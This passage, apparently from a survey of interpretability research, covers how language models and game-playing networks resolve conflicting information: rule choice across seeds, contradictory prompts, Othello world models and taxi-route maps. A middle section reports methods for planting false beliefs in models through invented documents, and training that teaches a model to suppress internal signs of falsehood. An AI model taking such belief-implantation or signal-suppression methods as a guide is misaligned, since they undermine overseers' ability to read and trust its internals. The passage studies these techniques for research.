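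Training a large model dozens of times would take a great deal of compute, so Zhao and colleagues used a less demanding method to look for two-peaked results. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained each further with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group near 0%. The experiment shows that separate clusters can occur in models trained on real text, although these clusters don't reflect a choice between two rules, because the low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format.

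In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues tested verb agreement in language models. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the hierarchical rule matches the verb to "dogs", and the linear rule matches it to the nearest noun, "donkey". They trained models with the GPT-2-small architecture on Wikipedia text that included sentences supporting the hierarchical rule over the linear one, then on English text with such sentences filtered out.

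Models whose first text was also English scored 61.5% on the main test, compared with 56.0% for models that had seen only filtered text and 50% for guessing. The gain was 1.7 percentage points when the first text was German and only 0.5 when it was Japanese. When the researchers used English both times but gave every word a new code for the second stage, the benefit disappeared. An abstract rule about sentence structure should carry over from one vocabulary to another, so the hierarchical rule in these models seems tied to the words with which they learned it.

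## Texts that contradict themselves or what the model has learned

When a text gives two values for the same fact, a reader needs a rule for choosing between them. The earlier document example had two such rules, taking the latest value and taking the rarest. They usually pick the same value in ordinary writing too, because an update tends to appear once, after several mentions of the old value.

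### A language in which the latest value is also the rarest

Liao and Liang used an artificial language to make the rules agree on every training document. Each statement has four tokens (the units of text that a network reads): an entity, an attribute, a value and a separator. A document contains 45 to 55 statements and ends by asking for the current value of one fact. A program generates new documents throughout training and reassigns the values in each one, so the networks cannot memorise the answers.

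The researchers varied the number of times a document repeats the old value, from 3 to 16, and the typical number of statements between the update and the question, from 2 to 16. This gave the 25 settings mentioned earlier, with three seeds for each. A made-up document, much shorter than the real ones, shows how the edit makes the two rules disagree:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Ana's hat is red | Ana's hat is red |
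| Statement 2 | Ben's cup is green | Ben's cup is green |
| Statement 3 | Ana's hat is red | Ana's hat is blue |
| Statement 4 | Ana's hat is red | Ana's hat is blue |
| Statement 5 | Ana's hat is blue | Ana's hat is blue |
| Latest colour of the hat | blue | blue |
| Rarest colour of the hat | blue | red |

The edit keeps the first "red" and changes the others to "blue". Liao and Liang calculated the shift in the odds towards the old value as follows:

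Δ = log [*P*(red) / *P*(blue)] after the edit − log [*P*(red) / *P*(blue)] before the edit.

A network that favours rare values should give a positive Δ, and one that favours frequently repeated values should give a negative Δ. If a network uses only the latest value, Δ should be close to zero, with either sign. Δ can be large even if the network's answer stays the same. For example, if the edit raised *P*(red) from 0.1% to 1% and lowered *P*(blue) from 98% to 97%, Δ would be about 2.3, but the network would still answer "blue".

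For each network, the researchers report what share of the 400 test documents had a positive Δ. As a control, they changed the same number of tokens in statements about a different fact. This had almost no effect on the odds.

### Equal accuracy, different rules

In 13 of the 25 settings, this share varied by more than 0.3 across the three seeds. The setting described earlier had the widest range, 0.88. With 400 documents, the sampling error is only about 0.025, so testing more documents would not reveal this variation across seeds. In eight settings, the share was above one half for some seeds and below it for others.

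Liao and Liang trace this to the training data, where the rules never disagree. The rules therefore produce the same error, and training has no basis for selecting one over another. Like the question-forming networks whose scores fell into two groups, these networks differ because of random choices made during training. This is a separate problem from a single network that fits several explanations, since here the networks themselves behave differently. Even with the same seed and data, spreading the training over twice as many steps changed the share by up to 0.55.

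The data still affect the odds of each outcome. Averaged over all seeds, the share rose from 0.48 when documents repeated the old value three times to 0.96 when they repeated it twelve times, then fell to 0.88 at sixteen, mostly because of one seed. Within a single network, documents with more copies of the old value also produced a stronger effect in 65 of the 75 runs, in whichever direction that network already tended.

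### A shortcut that comes first

Early in training, some networks used a cruder shortcut by copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. Every statement has four tokens, so the answer's position depends only on how many statements follow the update. If that number is equally likely to be any of *n* values, copying from one fixed position is right 1/*n* of the time. This gives a ceiling of 33% when *n* is 3 and 6% when *n* is 17. In the two settings with *n* = 3 that the researchers examined closely, accuracy levelled off within 2% of the ceiling.

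The networks then learned quite abruptly to look up the fact in the question, and their accuracy jumped to 100%. The timing was much more repeatable than the choice of rule. With three repetitions of the old value, the jump came after 4,220 to 6,100 training steps on average, depending on the seed. It came after 1,740 to 2,660 steps with five repetitions and after 740 to 1,180 with eight, so the ranges did not overlap.

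Testing before this jump gives a misleading result. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test beforehand found a positive Δ on fewer than 20% of documents. These networks could not yet look up the fact, so the test could not show how they would choose between its values, even though the low percentage looks like a clear preference for frequently repeated values.

Low accuracy would give a researcher reason not to trust a test at that stage, but later there may be no such sign. One network reached full accuracy by step 5,000, and its share stayed between 0.23 and 0.36 in tests up to step 10,000. By step 12,000 the share was 0.86, although accuracy had not changed and the training error had not moved unusually.

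Liao and Liang conclude that the training data determine when a mechanism appears, but not which one. Their results support this for individual runs, though the averages suggest that the data make some outcomes more likely. The conclusion is also limited to rules that never disagree in training. The networks had only 26 million parameters and learned a single artificial language, and Liao and Liang did not compare them with networks trained on data in which the rules sometimes conflict. Ordinary text probably contains some such conflicts, which would tend to favor one rule during training.

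### One wrong example among several right ones

A large language model's prompt can contradict itself. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* tests four models with up to 8 billion parameters on two tasks that they could not do without worked examples: inferring an arithmetic operation and inferring the meanings of invented words. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples. When a wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer usually followed the wrong example's rule (81% of the time in Qwen3-4B), so the errors were not simply random.

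Linear probes detected both rules most clearly in the early-to-middle layers. The researchers also decoded each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see what the model would answer at that point. Neither rule had much probability until the late layers, where both probabilities rose together. In the last layer, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. Without the wrong example, these probabilities were 0.53 and 0.

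The study calls this late stage "conflict resolution", but the conflict is still present in the final probabilities. The wrong rule received more than a third of the two rules' combined probability, which is more than its share of the examples. As with the duck-rabbit, the choice may not be complete until the software picks a word.

To find the components responsible, the researchers looked in the earlier layers for attention heads that attended heavily to one example and changed their output when that example was wrong. In the late layers, they looked for heads whose support for the correct rule fell most. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind usually improved performance, by up to 11% in one model, while switching off random heads made it worse. But in Qwen3-4B the improvement never exceeded 2%, so most of the effect in that model must come from elsewhere.

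### Planted facts against stored knowledge

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* compares conflicts between a picture and a text, between a picture and stored knowledge, and between a text and stored knowledge. Using the activations of three models, probes could classify the conflicts by kind, best in the middle and late layers. But each kind had its own test items, which also differed in other ways. For example, one model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens on the conflicts between picture and text and 239 on those between text and stored knowledge. The probes may therefore have partly detected the type of task.

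*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested whether a model's design affects how it handles a false statement. The study compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier words. The researchers placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among 8 or 30 true ones and then asked the model about it.

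At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the false fact on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. At 1.4 billion, the gap was much larger, 648 to 186. Failure to read the text does not fully explain Mamba's lower counts, because the larger Mamba models could nearly always repeat a planted true fact that they had not already learned. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models had learned.

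However, each prompt began with two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. The model was therefore supposed to repeat the false fact, and part of the gap may reflect how well each model follows a prompt. Sadi and colleagues also acknowledge that the two designs differ in more than attention, and that Mamba may read a planted line less reliably when the line conflicts with a stored fact.

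Lower accuracy after a false statement is also weak evidence that a model has accepted the statement. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. But adding true statements or repeating the model's own earlier answer also reduced accuracy, so a test needs both as controls.

### A logo with one stripe too many

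With pictures, stored knowledge often has the greater influence. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made small changes to familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked models to count. They tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all since superseded. Every model counted correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they usually gave the familiar number:

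| Altered picture | Correct count | Familiar or expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car or shoe logo | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flag | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Invented grid with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

No model could have memorised the grids, because they were new. The expected count here came from the pattern in the neighbouring cells, so not all of the bias in this test comes from stored knowledge.

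The models made the same kind of mistake on yes/no questions. When shown a five-legged puma, they tended to agree that it was an animal with four legs. Across all the altered pictures, they answered such questions correctly only 25% of the time. Their answers to the two questions were largely consistent with each other, but described the familiar object instead of the one in the picture.

Removing the background, or changing it so that the subject looked less familiar, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of familiar answers. This suggests that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer. But accuracy was still low, so the models also seem to be poor at counting.

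Vo and colleagues report that a linear probe determined the number of legs from a vision encoder's activations with 95% accuracy, and they suggest that the language model overrides this information. The five main models are closed, so the probe must have used other encoders. An image generator added the extra legs, so the probe may have picked up traces of the editing.

### Accepting what follows from a planted fact

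A model can repeat a planted fact with very little understanding. If it had made the fact part of a coherent picture, it would also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this with questions that combine a false premise with other things a model knows. The models generally did poorly and often used only their stored knowledge.

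In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got more positive results with 24 detailed false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, not 350 °F. They introduced each claim to Llama 3.3 70B through a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, or further training on 40,000 invented documents that treat the claim as true. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

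Both the prompt and the invented documents usually led to answers consistent with the false claim, even when the answer was several steps removed from it, but the direct edits did not. This is the best evidence here that models can work out the consequences of a planted fact. However, the documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, including some of its consequences, so the model may have read some of these instead of working them out.

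The grading was also fairly lenient. A second model judged whether each answer was closer to the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses a stricter grader, which accepts a step from one claim to another only if the answer itself states the link.

The two successful methods differed when the model was challenged. Prompted models often abandoned the claim when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, unless it contradicted basic science or history. One model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

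The internal evidence depends on the probe used. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the false claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, using a smaller model and testing the probe on claims left out of its training. It detected most of the planted claims, except the most plausible of those taught through documents. The researchers note that the probe may have responded to quirks of the invented documents, so detecting a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

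*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) distinguishes believing a fact from reasoning from it. When Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But it doesn't show that the model is incoherent, since people can reason consistently from a premise they think is false.

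They also decoded the model's middle layers into words while it processed a text based on the planted false fact. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly than without the planted fact. The model can thus use a premise while its activations still represent it as false.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a special tag before each document. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the trained model acted on it without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% before training. It also accepted many of the fact's consequences about as often as a model trained on that fact alone, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged.

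Words for falsehood also largely disappeared from the model's middle layers, but the tag may explain part of this. When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, those words were less prominent than in the original model but did not disappear. The training may partly have taught the model to suppress signs of falsehood whenever the tag is present.

### Stories that contradict themselves

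A model's output may not identify a contradiction even when there are signs of one inside the model. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human reading. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger after being described as someone who never worries about her diet (the coherent version) or as a strict vegetarian (the incoherent version).

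The researchers trained linear probes to tell the two versions apart, using activations either from the end of the contradictory sentence or from the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7:

| Model | Probe accuracy at the contradiction | Probe accuracy at the end | Rating of coherent stories | Rating of incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
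| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the two versions almost equally, although a probe applied at the contradiction could tell them apart four times out of five. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers chose where to apply it, while the model had to find the contradiction itself. The probe was less accurate at the end, but the information was not necessarily lost, since attention could still retrieve it from the earlier sentence.

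The models' activations separated the versions better when an event clashed with its setting, such as rain in a desert, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human reading times showed no such difference. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what a particular story established.

The researchers added a third version of the stories to check whether the probes detected contradiction or just surprise. In Mary's case, an acquaintance had mistaken her for someone else, so she was never a vegetarian and the cheeseburger makes sense. Probes distinguished these explained stories from the incoherent ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may register unexpected events more than contradictions. But the probes also did poorly at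 distinguishing the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, with 43% to 54% accuracy, so these results do not show which of the two the explained stories resemble.

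## Two board games that share their opening moves

Given a list of moves from a board game and a set of rules, a short program can work out the exact position. Coherence is harder to judge in stories, where people can disagree about whether a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is a contradiction. Since 2022, researchers have used this property of board games to study a small network called Othello-GPT. Later work trained similar networks on two games at once, so that the same list of moves could produce two different boards, depending on which game's rules applied.

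### A network that sees only lists of moves

Othello is played by two players on an 8×8 board, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so a square may change colour many times after someone has played there.

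In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. Each game was a list of up to 60 square names, such as C5. The network started from random weights and received no board, rules or colours. Its 20 million training games came from a program that picked legal moves at random, so the network learned which moves are legal, not which are good.

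Its top guess on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every training game that began with C5, one of black's four opening moves. A network trained on the remaining games made illegal guesses only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. Linear probes that labelled each square as black, white or empty were wrong for at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, a two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network it was still wrong for about 25% of squares, so the improvement came mostly from the trained network, not from the probe's own computation.

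To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted the mismatches. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

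This works as a conflict test because the moves imply one board and the edited activations imply another. The network followed the edited board. The results on unreachable boards are more convincing than those on reachable ones because no list of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the network can't have been using stored associations between move lists and legal replies.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right for 99.6% of squares in the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

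Suppose a signal is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this signal by another that tracks whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do.

Steering also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

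Kniazev and Fijalkow had the same difficulty with their Sudoku network. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above about 80%, but probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect. A low score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong property.

A high probe score also needs a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how much of an Othello board one can predict without working out any flips, using facts such as who played on a square and how long ago. These facts alone gave the right contents for about 80% of squares. In Garg's tests, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, far above this baseline. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below the baseline and so is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

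### Many local rules

We can't tell from the board's accuracy how the network computes the board. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this, but Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

Researchers in 2024 traced part of the computation to individual units and concluded that the network probably relies on many local heuristics. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of these units. When a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have trapped discs along that row. But the move may instead have been legal because of a diagonal. The row is then unchanged,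 and other units have to correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such units. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts when the unit is active from a short series of yes/no questions about the board and the latest move. Trees with at most four questions in a row gave good predictions for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5.

They then tested whether the units do what the trees describe. A move can be legal because of any of several lines of discs, so for each square they chose two such lines and switched off the units that matched one of them. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points where that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points where only the other line did. It fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 5.8% of the first cases and 1.5% of the second. The units therefore contribute to the predictions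 roughly as the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same answer.

The network may also use different methods at different stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. Yet steering the board representation still changed the late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to use both its board representation and shortcuts.

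The network also doesn't represent the whole board equally well. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that linear probes do worse on squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They explain this by dividing the training signal into three parts. A square's representation can improve because it helps predict the next move, because later predictions use it, or because the network uses the same weights throughout the game, including at points where the square does matter. For squares irrelevant to the next move, the first part was indistinguishable from zero but the other two were positive, so the network still learns these squares, though less reliably.

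The training games also matter. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games for training a second network, and its top guess was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a later finding that this type of network may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. That is a failure of joint consistency, because the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is.

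### One list of moves, two boards

In ordinary Othello, two lists of moves can lead to one board, but one list can't lead to two. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, made this possible by changing the rules. Their games use the same 64 squares but differ in how the board changes and sometimes in which moves are legal:

| Game | Starting discs | A move is legal if it | Trapped discs |
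|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | in the centre | traps an opponent's disc | all flip |
| NoMidFlip | in the centre | traps an opponent's disc | only the two at the ends of the line flip |
| DelFlank | spread out | is next to one of the player's own discs | leave the board |

Suppose X plays on the fifth square of a row, so that it reads X O O O X before any discs flip. In Classic, the row becomes X X X X X. In NoMidFlip, the middle disc stays O and the row becomes X X O X X. If only one or two discs are trapped in a line, the two games give the same result. The boards can therefore be identical for several moves, then differ on a single square and still allow many of the same moves.

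Chawla and colleagues trained networks with the same design as Othello-GPT on 40 million game records, half from each of two board games. The records are not labeled by game, so a sequence of moves that is legal in both is ambiguous and can be interpreted under either set of rules.

### The ideal prediction

The correct prediction for an ambiguous list is a weighted average. Let *s* be the moves so far, *g*₁ and *g*₂ the two games, and |*V*(*s*, *g*)| the number of legal moves after *s* in game *g*. The program that generates the games picks evenly among the legal moves, so the ideal probability of a next move *x* is

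*P*(*x* | *s*) = *P*(*g*₁ | *s*) · [*x* is legal in *g*₁] / |*V*(*s*, *g*₁)| + *P*(*g*₂ | *s*) · [*x* is legal in *g*₂] / |*V*(*s*, *g*₂)|,

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose both games are equally likely, the first allows 8 moves, the second allows 10, and 6 of these are the same:

| Move is legal in | Number of moves | Probability of each | Total probability |
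|---|---|---|---|
| both games | 6 | 0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125 | 0.675 |
| the first game only | 2 | 0.5/8 = 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| the second game only | 4 | 0.5/10 = 0.05 | 0.2 |

A network that predicted moves only for the first game would give no probability to moves that are legal only in the second, although one of these comes next a fifth of the time. Training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next move, so the penalty when one of those moves came next would be extremely large. To predict well, the network has to take both boards into account.

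The moves also determine the odds between the games. If the next move is one of the six shared ones, it had a probability of 1/8 in the first game and 1/10 in the second, so even odds become 10 to 8 in favor of the first game, or a probability of about 56%. Each shared move makes the game with fewer legal moves more likely, and a move that is legal in only one game shows which game is being played.

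The mixed networks came very close to the ideal. On a scale where 1 is the ideal prediction and 0 is an equal guess among all moves, the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip scored 0.991 on Classic games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games. Networks trained on one of these games scored about 0.005 higher. These averages include move lists that fit only one of the two games, so they don't measure performance separately on lists that fit both.

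### A shared board and a conflict signal

Linear probes found nearly the same directions for the two games, although one might expect such a network to keep two separate boards in two separate sets of directions. The cosine similarity between the two games' directions was about 0.95 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated) in the early and late layers. Steering a NoMidFlip position with the Classic directions also worked nearly as well as steering it with the NoMidFlip directions.

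Almost the same directions can represent two different boards, seemingly because the small differences between them are concentrated on the squares whose contents tend to differ between the games. In the last layer, the probability that a square's contents differ between the games accounted for 95% of the variation in how far apart its two directions were. Probes could also read the NoMidFlip contents of conflicting squares after an ambiguous list. They were most accurate at layer 5 and became less accurate as the game went on.

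Another experiment tested whether the representation depends on the names of the squares. The game Iago has the same rules as Classic, but its square names are scrambled. In a network trained on both, the directions for the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. The network had therefore learned the same structure for both games. But two separate copies of a mechanism could also differ by a rotation, so this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the interchangeable directions for Classic and NoMidFlip.

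The network must also represent which game is more likely. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct odds between Classic and NoMidFlip. In layers 1 to 4, these probes did no better than a probe given only the raw list of moves. From layer 5 onward, they were about 90% accurate.

To find the source of this signal, the researchers measured it before and after each layer's attention and its feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The signal was weak in the first three layers. The layer-4 feed-forward block amplified it about fivefold, and attention in layer 5 produced the largest single increase. One of that layer's eight attention heads produced most of this increase. Switching it off reduced the signal by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head.

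The signal in the layer-4 block's output distinguishes the two boards strongly on squares where they differ and hardly at all elsewhere. In effect, the block encodes where the games conflict, and the layer-5 head passes this information on in a form that later layers can use.

The researchers used steering to test whether this mechanism determines the network's predictions. They looked only at moves that are legal in exactly one of the two games and measured what share of the probability on those moves went to the ones legal in Classic. The ideal share need not be one half. In the worked example above, it is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.2), or about 0.38, for the first game, even though the two games are equally likely.

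The researchers found the direction for each game from one set of ambiguous lists and applied it to another set, before any move had ruled out either game. Steering towards Classic raised Classic's share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 0.01. The same treatment of the second most important head had no effect. The mechanism therefore controls which game the predictions follow, but steering towards Classic was much less complete, leaving nearly a third of this probability on NoMidFlip moves.

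In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers added a single direction for NoMidFlip at layer 5. The predicted moves shifted towards NoMidFlip, but the NoMidFlip board that the probes read in later layers hardly changed, even on the conflicting squares. This suggests that both boards were already available and that steering changed only how much each one affected the prediction.

Without the mechanism, the network still mostly kept the two games apart, so other parts of the network must help. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, while the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most of the lost probability seems to have gone to moves that are illegal in both games, which suggests that the removal also caused some general damage.

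### A reading that is almost never right

DelFlank usually has many more legal moves than Classic because a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. If it always had twice as many, ten shared moves would change even odds to 1,024 to 1 in favour of Classic.

Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most about one after move 12. Some much longer move lists are legal in both games. But when the network's input is one of these, it almost certainly comes from a Classic game, so the ideal prediction is practically the same as for Classic alone.

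Probes for the DelFlank board worked well on ordinary DelFlank games. On the lists that fit both games, their accuracy at layer 5 was only 67%, while probes for the Classic board reached 99%. The network appears to track the Classic board on these lists and to represent the DelFlank board less accurately than it does in ordinary DelFlank games.

The choice also happens earlier than with NoMidFlip. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 5 had essentially no effect, but steering at layer 2 or 3 changed the predictions substantially. The shift towards DelFlank moves was about three-quarters of the largest possible shift at the start of the game, falling to about 30% by move 30. Steering also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board at layer 5 from 67% to 77% when applied at layer 2, and to 76% when applied at layer 3. If a network drops a reading early, a researcher has to intervene early to recover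 it, and here the recovery was only partial.

The probe figures are hard to interpret without a baseline like Garg's. In ordinary Othello, a prediction that ignores flips is right for about 80% of squares. The figure for DelFlank must be different, but a score of 67% could reflect very little knowledge of the board. Steering might also raise the score just by making the activations more like those from the ordinary DelFlank games used to train the probe. The change in predicted moves is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a probe's accuracy.

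Chawla and colleagues conclude that a network keeps both readings while both are plausible and commits early to one when the other is very unlikely. This may be because a game with a probability of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the formula for the ideal prediction, so training gives the network little reason to work out that game's board. Rofin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poorly represented squares in ordinary Othello.

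By this account, early commitment is not a sign of incoherence. A conflict test on a lopsided input is also weak evidence of how the same network would treat a balanced one, because a network that represents only one reading may be able to represent two when the second is likely enough to affect its predictions.

However, the two pairs of games differ in more than plausibility. DelFlank also has a different starting position and a different test for legal moves, and its discs can disappear. Any of these differences might make its board harder to maintain alongside the Classic one. A cleaner experiment would mix Classic and NoMidFlip unevenly, with perhaps one NoMidFlip game in every thousand, to change the odds without changing the rules. Chawla and colleagues tested only even mixtures.

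### One training run for each network

They also trained each network only once, all with the same seed. Liao and Liang's document networks relied on different rules when only the seed changed, so a MetaOthello network trained with another seed might use a different head or settle the conflict in a different layer. The predictions should vary less, because training rewards the same mixture of the two games in every run.

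All the networks have the same eight-layer design and learned at most two games. A language model must handle far more than two sets of rules, most of which nobody has written down, and some appear in its training data much more often than others. A larger network might also have enough spare capacity to keep a representation of an unlikely board.

Finally, the evidence that the network drops the DelFlank board comes largely from linear probes. In 2022, linear probes made the Othello board look poorly represented because they were trained to distinguish black from white instead of "mine" from "yours". A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe for a better-chosen property, might find more of the DelFlank board than the 67% suggests.

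## A model of Manhattan taxi routes forced off course

Bad behaviour, like a low probe score, can make a network's internal model look worse than it is. The best-studied example is a set of transformers trained on directions for taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues judged these networks mainly by their output and concluded that none had learned a coherent map of Manhattan. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues replied that one of these networks contains an accurate map, the finding mentioned earlier.

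Each training example is a ride, written as a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and an end marker. The networks never see a map or coordinates. The researchers encoded the real street network as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets.

Vafa and colleagues generated the routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set. The first set contains shortest paths, the second contains shortest paths after random delays are added to the streets, as if from traffic, and the third contains random walks through the city.

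All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal more than 99% of the time, meaning that a street leaves the current intersection in that direction. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

### Two routes to the same corner

A model's ability to predict legal next turns is weak evidence that it has a map of the streets. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

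The paper's alternative comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple rule-based systems. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation, possibly several steps long, is legal after only one of them.

Imagine a small street grid, four corners wide (A to D, from west to east) and three corners tall (1 to 3, from south to north). All the streets are two-way, and the taxi starts at A1:

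| Route | Corner reached | Legal next turns | Is "East, East" legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, North | B2 | all four | yes |
| North, East | B2 | all four | yes |
| East, East, North | C2 | all four | no |

The first two routes end at the same corner, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The third route ends at a different corner. Distinguishing B2 from C2 requires a test of two turns, because a second "East" from C2 would leave the grid.

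The researchers count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression measure uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The program samples 30 complete continuations after the first route and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. A pair fails if any step is rejected, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

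The distinction measures use routes that lead to different states. Let *T* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not the second, such as "East, East" for B2 and C2. Let *M* be the set of shortest continuations that the network accepts after the first route but not the second. Then

distinction recall = the share of *T* that the network accepts after the first route only,

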